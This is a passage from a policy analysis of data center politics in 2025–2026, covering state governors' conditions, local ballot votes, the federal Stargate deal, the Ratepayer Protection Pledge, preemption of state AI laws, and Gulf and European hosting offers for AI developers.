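All three governors wanted to protect other customers from higher bills and raised concerns about water or the wider environment. Shapiro tied a sales tax exemption to his standards, while Abbott asked the legislature to end Texas's exemptions. Pennsylvania's standards include hiring and training local workers, and its order bans state agencies from signing nondisclosure agreements about data centers.

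From July 2027, each data center in Pennsylvania must report annually how much electricity, gas and water it used each month. It must also name the parent company of whoever runs the site or uses at least half of its capacity. If a frontier developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic leased a whole campus from a little-known landlord, this report could reveal it.

None of the published conditions concerns how AI models behave. Shapiro's eight-page order does not require developers to test models, report dangerous capabilities or limit what they train. Abbott's audit covers who owns a facility but not what its chips are used for. New York's order concerns the environment and ratepayers. Among the measures behind this summer's debate, only the proposed national moratorium ties construction to AI safeguards.

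One likely reason is the limit on formal authority that Emerson described. An environmental agency that withheld a water permit over a model's safety tests would be easy to challenge in court. The governors also had little to gain from trying. Annenberg found strong support for regulating AI, but the opposition that had grown since the spring was to data centers.

The industry is willing to meet most of these demands. Gerber reports that the American Infrastructure Alliance's proposed standards would have large users pay their own electricity costs, follow clear environmental rules and make enforceable commitments on water and community benefits. These standards are close to what Shapiro requires. The alliance wants such rules partly to stop local bans. Indiana counties alone had at least 24 temporary and three permanent bans by August.

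### The votes of November 2026

On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures that would restrict data centers, by CNBC's count in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Ohio had 21 measures, and its local governments had already passed 125 moratoriums, Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*.

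These votes are firmer evidence than a poll because people were making a real decision. But they took place where opponents had organized well enough to get a measure on the ballot, so they overstate opposition in the average American town. Each vote also binds only one place, and a developer can move to the next town, though that is harder if the next town has a moratorium too. Researchers at Caltech counted more than 50 counties with bans, almost all temporary, and at least 88 projects canceled by developers since 2021.

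It is less clear whether data centers also affected the congressional and state races, though there is some evidence that they did. In *‘Pitchfork Populism’ Over Data Centers Rattles Ohio’s U.S. Senate Race*, Gearino (2026) describes how the issue had barely registered with Ohio candidates in 2025 but by October 2026 was prominent in a Senate race that could decide control of the chamber. In POLITICO's October poll, 47% said they would be more likely to support a Democrat who opposed a data center. Miller (2026), in *How data centers lost in the midterm elections*, calls data centers a clear loser of the midterms, regardless of how the parties did.

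The newsletter Transformer, by contrast, concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, which suggests the result had broader causes. Polls about what would make people "more likely" to support a candidate are also poor evidence, because many people who answer "more likely" would have voted for that candidate's party anyway.

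Candidates had often moved to the same side, too. Ohio's Democratic nominee for governor, Amy Acton, proposed a conditional moratorium. Her Republican opponent, Vivek Ramaswamy, then said the industry had "badly failed to earn the trust" of Ohioans and called for data center companies to pay the power bills of people living nearby, according to OPB's *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines* (2026). A voter who disliked data centers therefore had less reason to choose between them on that issue. An issue can change what both candidates promise but have little visible effect on the election result.

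On the evidence so far, the local explanation of how people voted is the safer one. A better test would compare the swing in places with a proposed data center to the swing in similar places without one. Hochul, Abbott and Shapiro all acted without such evidence, between 11 and 16 weeks before the election. *Ohio's midterm elections pushed back on data centers* (Pirani, 2026) reports that the industry, in response to the Ohio results, now says it will work to earn local trust there.

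## Case histories of bargaining with the US federal government

The federal government can affect dozens of sites at once through its land, loans, permits and influence over regulators, while a county can delay only one site at a time. Frontier developers have dealt with the second Trump administration over all four since its first full day in office.

### Stargate at the White House

On January 21, 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Masayoshi Son of SoftBank and Larry Ellison of Oracle joined President Trump at the White House to announce Stargate. According to Just Security, Son promised to invest $100 billion at first and $500 billion within five years, and Trump predicted it would create over 100,000 American jobs "almost immediately". SoftBank took responsibility for the venture's finances and OpenAI for its operations.

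The partners needed investors, permits and a lot of electricity, and Trump wanted a large investment to announce. He said he would use emergency declarations to help them get power, including from their own plants. Trump gave the project publicity, but he did not start it. Ellison spoke of data centers already under construction in Texas, and work at Abilene had begun in the second quarter of 2024, when Biden was president.

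Neither side could enforce what the other promised. The partners owe no penalty if they invest less, and the figure of 100,000 jobs looks too high for construction alone. Building unions expect more than 2,500 workers at the 1.4 GW site in Michigan. At that rate, building all 10 GW at once would employ about 18,000 people, so most of the jobs would have to be at suppliers, in operations or in the wider economy. A year after the launch, OpenAI's *Stargate Community* (2026) put the venture "well beyond halfway" to 10 GW, but that was planned capacity, and only Abilene was running.

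Federal help since then has gone mainly to energy companies. The Department of Energy's *Powering America's AI Future* lists the department's loans to Constellation and to Southern Company's subsidiaries, along with Wright's request that FERC speed up connections for large customers. Microsoft is Constellation's customer at Crane, and any developer would gain from faster connections. If the launch had won Stargate's partners special treatment, they should have received more help than their rivals.

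The best candidate for such treatment is a former uranium enrichment site in Portsmouth, Ohio, where the Department of Energy is working with SoftBank and AEP Ohio on 10 GW of generation, as much as Stargate's entire goal. The department expects the federal site to become the world's largest data center and power complex, with 10,000 construction jobs and more than 2,000 permanent ones. The department does not name OpenAI as a user, and SoftBank could rent the space to someone else.

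### Energy Department land

Trump published his AI Action Plan in July 2025 and signed an order to speed up federal permits for data centers. Projects can qualify if they add more than 100 MW of demand or if the sponsor commits at least $500 million. At Stargate's average cost, $500 million pays for only 10 MW, so practically any data center a frontier developer wants would qualify. The order also removed clean energy rules, according to RCR Wireless' *US DoE selects four federal sites for AI DC projects*. Biden had offered federal land a week before he left office, but for data centers with new clean power.

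The plan and related orders directed agencies with "significant land portfolios" to look for sites (Marshall, 2025, *DOE picks 4 sites to build data centers on federal land*). The Energy Department chose the Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. These sites have ample land and long histories of nuclear work. They also match Anthropic's request that month for federal sites where a developer would not need state or local zoning approval.

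The offers have had uneven results. The Department of Energy opened its first competition, for the Idaho site, in September 2025 (*Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects*, 2025), but published reports of the later awards name no winner there. At Savannah River, the department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, chose the engineering contractor Amentum in July 2026. NNSA (2026) described a 1 GW data center with its own power supply, and the on-site plants would have 2 GW of capacity, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026). However, Amentum had won only the right to negotiate a lease.

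Nine days later the department announced a partnership to build at Paducah. Tamborrino (2026), in *$100B data center campus coming to DOE land in Kentucky*, puts the campus's cost at $100 billion, which would pay for about 2 GW at Stargate's average cost per gigawatt. The campus will include a gas complex, according to ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026). The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) forecasts about 8,000 construction jobs and 600 permanent ones, or one permanent job for every $167 million of the campus's cost. A town hoping for long-term jobs might be disappointed, though it could still gain tax revenue.

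The Department of Energy promoted two sites at Oak Ridge in October 2025 and asked companies for proposals, but Oak Ridge has gained nothing so far. Pounds reports in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* that by August 2026 the department was not accepting proposals and had turned its attention to Ohio and Kentucky. The Portsmouth site in Ohio was not among the original four. The federal government, like a county, can withdraw an offer of land after companies have spent money on proposals.

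The named winners, SoftBank and Amentum, are not frontier developers. OpenAI or Anthropic may still become tenants, but they would depend on a landlord that itself depends on the federal government. Development on federal land has also been slow so far. A year after the department chose its sites, it was only about to negotiate a lease at Savannah River, whereas xAI took about five months to get its first 139 MW running in an old factory in Memphis.

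Federal leases would at least be enforceable in court if a tenant failed to build or the department withheld land it had leased. The government could also use a lease to set conditions for security or the testing of AI models, which would give it leverage that no county has. Any such conditions would be in the detailed terms of the leases, not in the announcements about jobs and investment.

### The tax credits companies were slow to defend

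Developers also wanted to keep the tax credits for wind and solar power, which Trump was determined to end. In 2025 Congress debated a tax law that would cut the credits short. The Information reported during the debate that technology, utility and energy companies had stayed out of it for months, then begun a large campaign to save the credits. In its headline, the publication attributed the delay to fear of "Trump's wrath". Steve LeVine, who wrote the article, said that few Republicans were prepared to defy the president and that the conservative Freedom Caucus had vowed to fight any attempt to keep the subsidies.

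If the report is right, this is the clearest case of a government changing what developers said about energy without asking them for anything. It fits the prediction that a company waiting for federal permits would avoid criticizing federal policy on wind and solar. But the companies may have stayed silent for reasons other than fear, and their later behavior is mixed evidence.

The credits were probably worth less to developers than the energy companies' alarm might suggest. The production credit for wind and solar was worth about $30 per MWh. If a 1 GW site bought only subsidized power and the sellers passed on the whole credit, the site would save about $263 million a year. At the revenue assumed earlier, it would earn that much in less than ten days. A company could reasonably decide that the saving was not worth a quarrel with a president who could delay its permits for months. It could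 also decide that the saving was not worth much lobbying under any president, and outsiders could not tell from its silence which reason applied.

Developers had a stronger reason to care because solar farms and batteries are among the quickest power sources to build. Fewer of them could mean a longer wait for electricity. The companies LeVine described feared for the expansion of AI data centers as well as their electricity costs.

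The version of the same bill that the House passed in May 2025 would also have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. A technology company that wanted this ban had reason not to attack the rest of the bill. Others may have expected the Senate to soften the repeal, or left the lobbying against it to wind and solar companies, which had far more to lose. Lobbying reports name only the bill, so they don't show which of these reasons applied.

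Anthropic warned against favoring some power sources over others in July, only weeks after Trump signed the law, which suggests that AI companies were not generally afraid to raise the subject. OpenAI was more accommodating. In October it asked to extend to AI data centers a tax credit that the same law had made more generous. Trump already supported the credit, which suggests that companies adapted their requests to the president more than they stopped making them.

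The late campaign was at best a partial success. To keep their credits, wind and solar projects had to start construction by July 4, 2026, or begin operating by the end of 2027, while nuclear, geothermal and battery projects kept theirs into the 2030s. The companies received no promise in return for their months of silence, so the silence, even if deliberate, was closer to caution than to a bargain.

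### Who first promised to pay

By the end of 2025, the White House wanted data centers built quickly, but voters were angry about electricity bills and the midterm elections were less than a year away. That December, according to Power Magazine, Amazon released a study it had commissioned asserting that its existing data centers already covered their full electricity costs. Amazon was defending its current practice and did not make a new commitment.

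Microsoft made the first major promise on January 13, 2026. In *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure* (2026), the company said it would ask utilities and state commissions to charge it enough to cover its costs, and called it "both unfair and politically unrealistic" to expect the public to pay for AI's electricity. Trump had announced the day before that his team was working with Microsoft. Latitude Media's *Microsoft to pay its own way for power hungry data centers* quotes his demand that companies building data centers "pay their own way".

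OpenAI followed on January 20 (Reuters, *OpenAI unveils plan to keep data-center energy costs in check*, 2026). Anthropic made its promise on February 11. By then, the White House had a draft agreement and was discussing it with large technology companies (Plautz, *Anthropic pledges to cover data center electricity costs*, 2026). Trump introduced the Ratepayer Protection Pledge in his State of the Union speech on February 24, and seven companies signed it on March 4 (EPA, 2026).

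Microsoft therefore published first, but the White House was already pressing for such promises. Each probably helped the other. Trump could show voters that companies would pay, and the companies could show local officials that the president vouched for them. *The pledge to protect ratepayers from AI data center costs needs enforcement* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026) argues that the signers hoped to make it politically safe for officials to protect customers while supporting AI. The Brookings Institution, which published the commentary, discloses that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are among its donors.

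The administration had changed its emphasis quickly. Klaus and MacCarthy note that the word "ratepayer" did not appear in the 16-page directive that the Energy Department sent to FERC less than six months before the pledge. The directive had already proposed that large customers pay for the grid upgrades they caused, but by March the White House was promoting that principle at a ceremony.

### Four versions of the promise

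The texts differ in ways that matter to other customers' bills.

| Subject | Microsoft, January 13 | OpenAI, January 20 | Anthropic, February 11 | White House pledge, March 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid upgrades | Pays for those its data centers need | Pays for those its demand requires | Pays 100%, through its monthly charges | Pays for all |
| New power plants | Plans and contracts in advance with utilities | Funds or adds generation, depending on the site | Works to add enough to match its needs | Builds, brings or buys enough for new demand |
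| Higher market prices | No separate promise | No separate promise | Estimates and covers its effect until new plants open | General promise to protect customers |
| Power reserved but not used | No separate promise | No separate promise | No separate promise | Pays anyway |
| Help during shortages | No separate promise | Can cut demand | Invests in systems that cut demand | Offers backup generation where possible |
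| Sites | Those it builds, owns and operates | Stargate sites | Those that partners develop for it; still studying leases of existing sites | Wherever signers build |

Only Anthropic promised to estimate how much its demand raises other customers' prices and to cover the increase, which could be expensive. In the earlier example of a tight capacity market, 5 GW of data centers raised other customers' payments by $4.7 billion a year, or about $950 million per gigawatt. That is nearly twice the $526 million that a 1 GW site would pay for its own power, but less than a tenth of the site's assumed revenue.

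But Anthropic's promise does not yet fully cover capacity that it leases in existing data centers, such as Colossus 1. The company was still "exploring further ways" to deal with the effects of its work there. Because Anthropic rents so much of its computing, it can make a generous promise at limited cost, at least until it builds more of its own sites.

The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) is stronger than the other promises on unused power. In it, companies agree to pay for the power and equipment that utilities bring online for them "whether they use the electricity or not". Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had opposed AEP Ohio's tariff, which requires payment for at least 85% of reserved capacity, but in the pledge they promised, in general terms, to pay for all of it.

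The companies can accept these commitments more easily in a pledge than in a tariff, under which a utility such as AEP Ohio can bill them. The pledge has no penalty, audit or reporting requirement, and companies need only "voluntarily negotiate" special rates with utilities and states. Trump went further in the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026), writing that the companies "guarantee" no increase in household electricity costs and declaring the commitments national policy, but he gave households no way to enforce that guarantee. The Regulatory Assistance Project's *Ratepayer protection reality part 1* observes that the pledge does not directly change state or federal policy.

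The government promised nothing in return in the pledge itself. Microsoft and Anthropic had paired their promises with support for faster permits and connections, so they plainly hoped for help with delays. At the revenue assumed earlier, a company that pays an extra $500 million a year to open six months sooner would come out ahead for the first ten years. But signing the pledge does not entitle a company to a faster permit, and a company that breaks it would not lose its place in any queue.

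### The expansion in July

The March signers also lacked the power to keep the whole promise, because they can offer to pay more but utilities and state regulators set retail rates (Stanciuc 2026, *The White House's next AI energy pledge targets the utilities*). On July 23, Trump expanded the pledge to 23 governors, all Republicans, and at least 187 companies, including 55 utilities and 27 data center developers (Boak and Daly 2026, *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills*).

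Trump told the governors and executives to persuade their communities to accept data centers. If they refused the money, he said, "somebody else is going to take it". Lindblom thought businesses seldom need to threaten to invest elsewhere, and the president made that threat for them. He also promised that electricity bills would fall because data centers would have power left over to sell to the grid.

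By late November, the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* web page listed more than 300 organizations and said the pledge protected 263 million Americans. That figure is roughly the number of people the signers serve, whether or not their bills have been shown to be lower. On the same page, the White House responds to the complaint that the pledge is unenforceable by pointing out that governors and utilities have now joined. But governors do not set rates, and in states such as Georgia they do not choose the commissioners who do.

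The list also does not include Constellation, Vistra or Talen, although owners of power plants collect most of the money when scarcity raises capacity prices. Anthropic is also absent. It was in a dispute with the Pentagon when the other developers signed, and it is unclear whether it declined or the White House left it out. Amazon and xAI did sign, so the pledge covers some of the companies that rent computing capacity to Anthropic, though it may not be binding.

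Governors who signed the pledge also remained free to restrict data centers. Greg Abbott joined in July and halted new connections in Texas 11 days later. His audit gave regulators power over developers that the pledge had not.

### Evidence of compliance

The pledge's signers publish no common record of what they have paid, so any judgment must rest on particular sites and disputes. Before the pledge, Microsoft supported a special rate for very large customers in Wisconsin, and OpenAI said its developer partners there would cover all the power infrastructure costs through a dedicated rate. Microsoft had also contracted for 7.9 GW of new generation in the Midwestern market, more than double its current consumption there. If most of that is wind and solar, it will produce far less than 7.9 GW on average, so the surplus may be smaller than it sounds.

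OpenAI's Michigan site shows how a company could protect households without meeting the pledge's first commitment. The utility DTE will supply the site from existing resources, and the project will pay for new batteries. The pledge calls for power from "new or otherwise additive power plants", whereas batteries help at peak times but generate no electricity. OpenAI expects DTE's other customers to gain because the site will share the grid's fixed costs. Those customers could gain without a new power plant if DTE has enough spare capacity.

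Some large nuclear contracts may not meet the same commitment. Only about a quarter of the capacity in Google's October 2026 deal with Constellation was new. Google could still keep its promise by adding plants elsewhere, but outsiders can't check whether it does without a public account of each company's new demand and new supply.

The results of PJM's July 2026 auction are the hardest evidence to reconcile with Trump's guarantee. The auction took place four months after the ceremony, and the market monitor attributed $6.3 billion of its cost to data centers. Not all of those data centers belong to companies that signed the pledge, and the signers have until June 2028, when the charges begin, to bring new plants online. But the pledge does not require them to refund the difference if they fail. The administration blames PJM, and a White House spokeswoman accused it of failing to carry out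 principles that the region's 13 governors had signed.

Matthew Freedman of the consumer group Utility Reform Network says some signers of the pledge opposed a California bill that would have made them keep their promises. This does not mean they broke the pledge, since they may have objected to other parts of the bill, but it does suggest that they want to decide for themselves how to comply. An environmental statement in CleanTechnica's *Utilities & Big Tech Pay Lip Service, “Pledge” to Keep Costs Down* (2026) reports "minimal tangible progress", but its examples are mostly coal and gas plants rather than unpaid bills.

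State rules are narrower than the pledge but more binding. In Virginia, the largest data center market, new terms require customers of 25 MW or more to pay at least 85% of contracted transmission and distribution costs and 60% of generation costs for at least 14 years. Klaus and MacCarthy think such tariffs, not the pledge, will decide whether households are protected. A Virginia customer that used no electricity would still owe 60% of the generation cost, while a signer of the pledge has promised to pay 100%. Households still have reason to prefer the state requirement, because the utility can collect that payment.

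Even full compliance might not win over the opponents of data centers. Klaus and MacCarthy report that in the Gallup poll that found 71% opposed, half of the opponents cited the effect on resources as a reason and only 15% cited higher bills or energy costs. The developers and the White House have concentrated on costs, the complaint that is easiest to address with money.

### Energy and state AI laws in one package

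The administration also wanted preemption, meaning federal law that overrides state AI laws. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from the tax bill. Soon after this direct approach failed, the administration began to combine preemption with energy policy in the AI Action Plan, which called for more power plants and faster permits and told agencies to steer AI funding away from states with burdensome AI rules.

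In December 2025 Trump tried to achieve part of this by executive order. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, threatened to withhold some of the states' federal broadband money, and asked his advisers to draft a law for Congress. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so its effect depended on the courts, the threat to withhold money, and whether Congress would act.

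In the order, Trump told his advisers not to propose overriding state laws that protect children or, except through general permitting reforms, state laws on data center infrastructure. The administration was thus willing to shield developers from state rules on AI models but not from the zoning boards and utility commissions that could delay their data centers. Republican governors such as Abbott also value the power to regulate data centers, and trying to remove it would have divided Trump's party.

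In March 2026, the same month that companies signed the pledge, the White House sent Congress its legislative framework. It asked lawmakers to protect households from data centers' electricity costs, speed up federal permits, make it easier for developers to generate power on site, and override state AI laws that burden development. Developers wanted faster permits, many lawmakers wanted to be seen protecting households, and opponents of state AI rules wanted those rules overridden. This fits Yandle's account, because the promise to households made the whole package easier to defend.

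A package of this kind works only if lawmakers cannot get the popular part separately. But the House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act on its own, by 417 to 3, without having to vote on state AI laws. In July 2026, just after the House energy committee approved that bill, the committee's chairman, Brett Guthrie, released a draft that combined 19 bills on grid capacity, energy permits and demand from large customers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *House Committee Approves Package to Address Data Centers’ Growing Energy Demands*. None of those aims requires Congress to override a state AI law. Guthrie's committee had also written the ban that the Senate removed in 2025, so he had reason to know how much harder preemption would be to pass.

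Developers backed different parts of the package. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI laws and help with energy infrastructure in a single submission. Google also asked for both that month. Meta and Microsoft joined Google in the AI Infrastructure Coalition, which promotes the Action Plan as a whole, though individual members may not support every part of it.

Anthropic welcomed the Action Plan's infrastructure measures but opposed stopping states from passing AI safety laws while there were no federal ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly criticized the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws a month before the Senate vote. Anthropic was forecasting at the time that American AI would need 50 GW of power by 2028, so it was asking the administration for help with electricity while opposing one of the administration's main aims for AI.

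## Case histories of foreign governments that offer power

A developer that wants fewer approvals, or less dependence on the American government, can look for sites abroad. Several governments in the Persian Gulf and Europe have offered AI companies electricity, land and sometimes money. The largest offer has come from the United Arab Emirates (UAE), where OpenAI and its partners are building a 1 GW site called Stargate UAE.

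### What a host can offer

Abu Dhabi, the UAE's capital and richest emirate, has far fewer independent authorities that could delay a data center than an American state does. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, the AI company leading the project, and chairs MGX, a state-backed fund that invests in AI. The ruling family can therefore offer a site, electricity and capital together without a zoning vote.

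Delay costs developers far more than electricity does, so speed should attract them more than cheap power. But so far the UAE, a monarchy, has not clearly built faster than the United States. The partners announced Stargate UAE in May 2025, and *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reports that the two buildings for the first 200 MW were complete in early December 2026, about 19 months later. xAI needed only about five months for its first 139 MW in Memphis, and the site in Abilene, Texas, passed 1 GW in about two and a half years. War disrupted life in the UAE during construction, however, and later phases may go faster.

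The UAE's spare energy also has limits. Stargate UAE is the first part of a planned 5 GW campus, which could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). Data centers used a similar share of Ireland's electricity in 2024. The UAE would probably have to build power plants for the full campus, as an American utility would, though it can make that decision more quickly.

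Gulf governments want AI to help their economies grow without oil and gas. *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), an article in the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah, describes how the UAE and Saudi Arabia have promoted themselves as reliable places to find land and plentiful energy. Humain, a state-backed Saudi company, plans more than 6 GW of data center capacity.

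### The Stargate UAE agreement

In May 2025, President Trump and the UAE's president attended the launch of the campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called the campus the largest such project outside the United States and linked it to a new AI agreement between the two governments. A week later, G42, OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, SoftBank and Cisco announced Stargate UAE. According to Converge Digest's *Stargate UAE*, G42 builds the site, OpenAI and Oracle operate it, and Nvidia supplies the chips.

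The UAE's arrangements with the United States and OpenAI covered more than electricity. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* announced that the UAE would invest in Stargate's American sites and become the first country to "enable ChatGPT nationwide". OpenAI would also help the UAE use its tools in government, energy, health care and education. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) adds that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for Nvidia chips and other American technology.

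In *G42 receives US approval for advanced AI chip exports*, the company's chief executive, Peng Xiao, later promised to match what it builds in the UAE with construction in the United States. If he meant gigawatt for gigawatt, matching the full campus would cost $250 billion at Stargate's average cost per gigawatt. The UAE had already pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, so the sum is possible, but neither promise has a published schedule.

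The partners have planned 5 GW, committed to 1 GW, and finished buildings for 0.2 GW. A finished building may still lack chips, cooling or power, and by early December no one had announced that the first phase was running.

Vernon's obsolescing bargain applies only partly here because G42 is constructing the buildings, so much of the immovable investment belongs to the host. If OpenAI left, G42 would have an expensive site and need another tenant that the US government approved of.

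### Washington's control over the chips

The UAE could not fill the site with advanced American chips without US permission. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". If each chip needs 2 to 3 kW, including its share of the power for servers and cooling, 35,000 chips would use 70 to 105 MW. G42's chips would therefore use at most about half of the first phase's power capacity.

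The two governments reportedly agreed on a much larger quota of 500,000 chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 (Middle East AI News, *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*). On the same assumption, that quota would fill 1 to 1.5 GW of data centers each year. The UAE's ambassador in Washington said the first chips under the agreement arrived in May 2026, a year after the launch.

Outsiders know little about the security conditions. G42 has its own compliance system, which it says the Commerce Department approved. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (January 2026) suggested publishing the requirements so that other countries would know what to expect. Publication would also help outsiders judge whether the rules could keep China from getting the chips or remote access to them.

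The Commerce Department eased its export controls on the UAE in July 2026. The UAE government and approved companies, including G42, its subsidiary Core42, and American companies such as Amazon and xAI, no longer need a license for each purchase, according to Freifeld's *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips* (2026). Sellers must still check that the recipient and every end user are on the approved list, according to Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026). Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* notes that G42 and Core42 are the only Emirati companies on the list, and that their approval expires on April 6, 2027, unless the department gives notice. The United States can therefore reconsider long before the campus is complete.

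The department cited the UAE's help in the war with Iran, its status as a defense partner, its trade with the United States and its investments there, which the department valued at over $1 trillion. These reasons had little to do with electricity. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) found it unclear what the United States got in return for easing the rules.

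The department also promised to "favorably review" applications involving MGX, which had used a digital currency from a company linked to Trump's family to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Critics suspect that this investment was another motive for the rule. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren wanted the commerce secretary to testify about the rule. The timing does not prove that the investment led to the promise, and the war gave the administration a separate reason to reward the UAE.

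OpenAI still depended on the American government when it went abroad for power, because the new project needed Trump's approval. OpenAI thanked him in the announcement for "making it possible". A developer with a site in Texas, by contrast, needs no export license for its chips.

### Damage from the war with Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran in February 2026, and Iran retaliated against Gulf countries that host American forces. In March, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon Web Services data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Six months later, Reuters found that Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted.

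Stargate UAE was under threat as well. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video with a map of the site, which lies near an air base that hosts American troops. No published report describes damage to the site. Al-Eqtisadiah reported that builders took measures to protect their workers at the height of the war and kept working.

The war may change the later phases more. Six people familiar with the UAE's plans told Reuters in September that the country was revising them. Four expected a network of data centers around the country instead of one campus. Officials were considering underground buildings, air defenses, blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned. Reuters could not determine what the changes would cost or how long they would take.

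Spreading out the campus would make it harder to destroy but less useful for training the largest models. The smaller sites could still run finished models for nearby users, a use OpenAI has always stressed, noting that up to half the world's population lives within 2,000 miles. But the extra protection would raise the cost of a site that was supposed to be attractive because it was cheap and easy to build.

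### Anthropic takes the money but not the site

Anthropic refused Saudi investment in 2024 on national security grounds, although an Emirati firm later bought much of the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX's stake in the company. In a message to employees that WIRED obtained in July 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he now wanted to seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. He estimated that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and wrote that without it "it is substantially harder to stay on the frontier".

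Amodei admitted that the investments would enrich dictators, which he called "a real downside". But he distinguished taking their money from giving them AI hardware, which he considered dangerous. He thought selling AI services in the region was purely good if Anthropic built no data centers there and enforced its usage policy, according to Tangermann, in *Leaked Slack Messages Show CEO of “Ethical AI” Startup Anthropic*.

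Anthropic would accept only "purely financial" investments that gave investors no formal control. He wrote that the prospect of money in future rounds could still give them "some soft power", and worried that the largest sums might come with other requests (Kurko (2025), in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*). Pfeffer and Salancik had given a similar warning about complying with demands.

Amodei blamed competition for Anthropic's change of mind and accused the United States of failing to prevent a "race to the bottom" in which companies gained by getting closer to Gulf governments. Once its rivals took the money, Anthropic would have put itself at a disadvantage by refusing. This explains why a company might abandon a rule it still believed in, but a company that simply wanted the money would also find the argument convenient.

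Anthropic then did what the memo proposed. In February 2026 it raised $30 billion in a round co-led by MGX, with Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, QIA, among the significant investors (Anthropic, 2026). QIA was already a shareholder, since it described its purchase as an increase (QIA, 2026). MGX invested again in May, when Anthropic raised $65 billion. MGX has also invested in OpenAI (The National, 2026) and, according to UAE Perspectives, in xAI.

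These purchases probably gave MGX a small share of Anthropic. Investors in the February round bought about 7.9% of the company in total, and those in the May round about 6.7%. More than 30 other investors joined in February, so by then Anthropic could probably have replaced MGX's money, even if it could not have in July 2025.

Anthropic also seems to have kept to its distinction between money and hardware. Its large computing agreements as of May, totaling more than 10 GW, were with three American companies, Google, Broadcom and SpaceX, according to The Decoder's *Claude company Anthropic nears a trillion-dollar valuation*.

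The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (2026) accuses Anthropic of a double standard. In a policy paper that May, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in AI and criticized China's use of AI for repression, but did not mention its own Emirati investor. The Intercept cites evidence linking G42 to surveillance of dissidents. The omission could reflect the soft power Amodei had predicted, or the paper's focus on China, which is much closer than the UAE to matching the United States in AI. Amodei's 2024 essay, which The Intercept contrasts with the investments, warned about authoritarian governments in general, so it is hard to tell whether Anthropic has become quieter about the UAE.

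### OpenAI's case for partner states

OpenAI presents Stargate UAE as a way to give American allies "access to transformative AI responsibly and securely". The site was the first in OpenAI for Countries, a program through which the company sought ten partnerships in the first phase and promised a network built on democratic values. The UAE bans political parties and has no free press, so its government does not reflect those values. OpenAI's argument is stronger as a claim about alliances, because a country that runs on American chips and models has less reason to turn to China, and the United States can set conditions.

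OpenAI and Amodei disagree about whether American control would last once the hardware was in another country. The UAE's break with China and Washington's power to cut off new chips both support OpenAI's view. Amodei's view is stronger if the host could seize chips it already has, or use them for surveillance while meeting the formal conditions. Because those conditions are secret, it is hard to say who is right. The war has also shown that a third country can destroy the hardware, which strengthens the case for building elsewhere whatever the host intends.

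### Power from European democracies

France has a surplus of electricity, mostly from nuclear plants. It exported a net 89 TWh in 2024, enough to run ten 1 GW sites all year. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of planned private investment in AI and promoted France's nuclear power as a reason to build there. The state offered sites with faster grid connections.

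The UAE promised €30 billion to €50 billion for a data center campus in France. In May 2025, the Emirati investment firm MGX, the French state investment bank Bpifrance, Nvidia and the French AI company Mistral announced plans for a 1.4 GW campus near Paris. France would supply the electricity, the UAE much of the capital and the United States the chips. France wanted jobs and a stronger AI industry of its own, so its plan gave a central role to Mistral rather than an American developer.

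Norway offered hydropower. In July 2025, OpenAI announced Stargate Norway with the data center company Nscale and the Norwegian industrial group Aker. Nscale and Aker planned to own the site equally. Under the launch plans, which may differ from what was built, the first phase near Narvik, in the north, would have 230 MW. Norwegian startups and researchers would get priority access to the computing, and customers elsewhere in northern Europe could use the rest.

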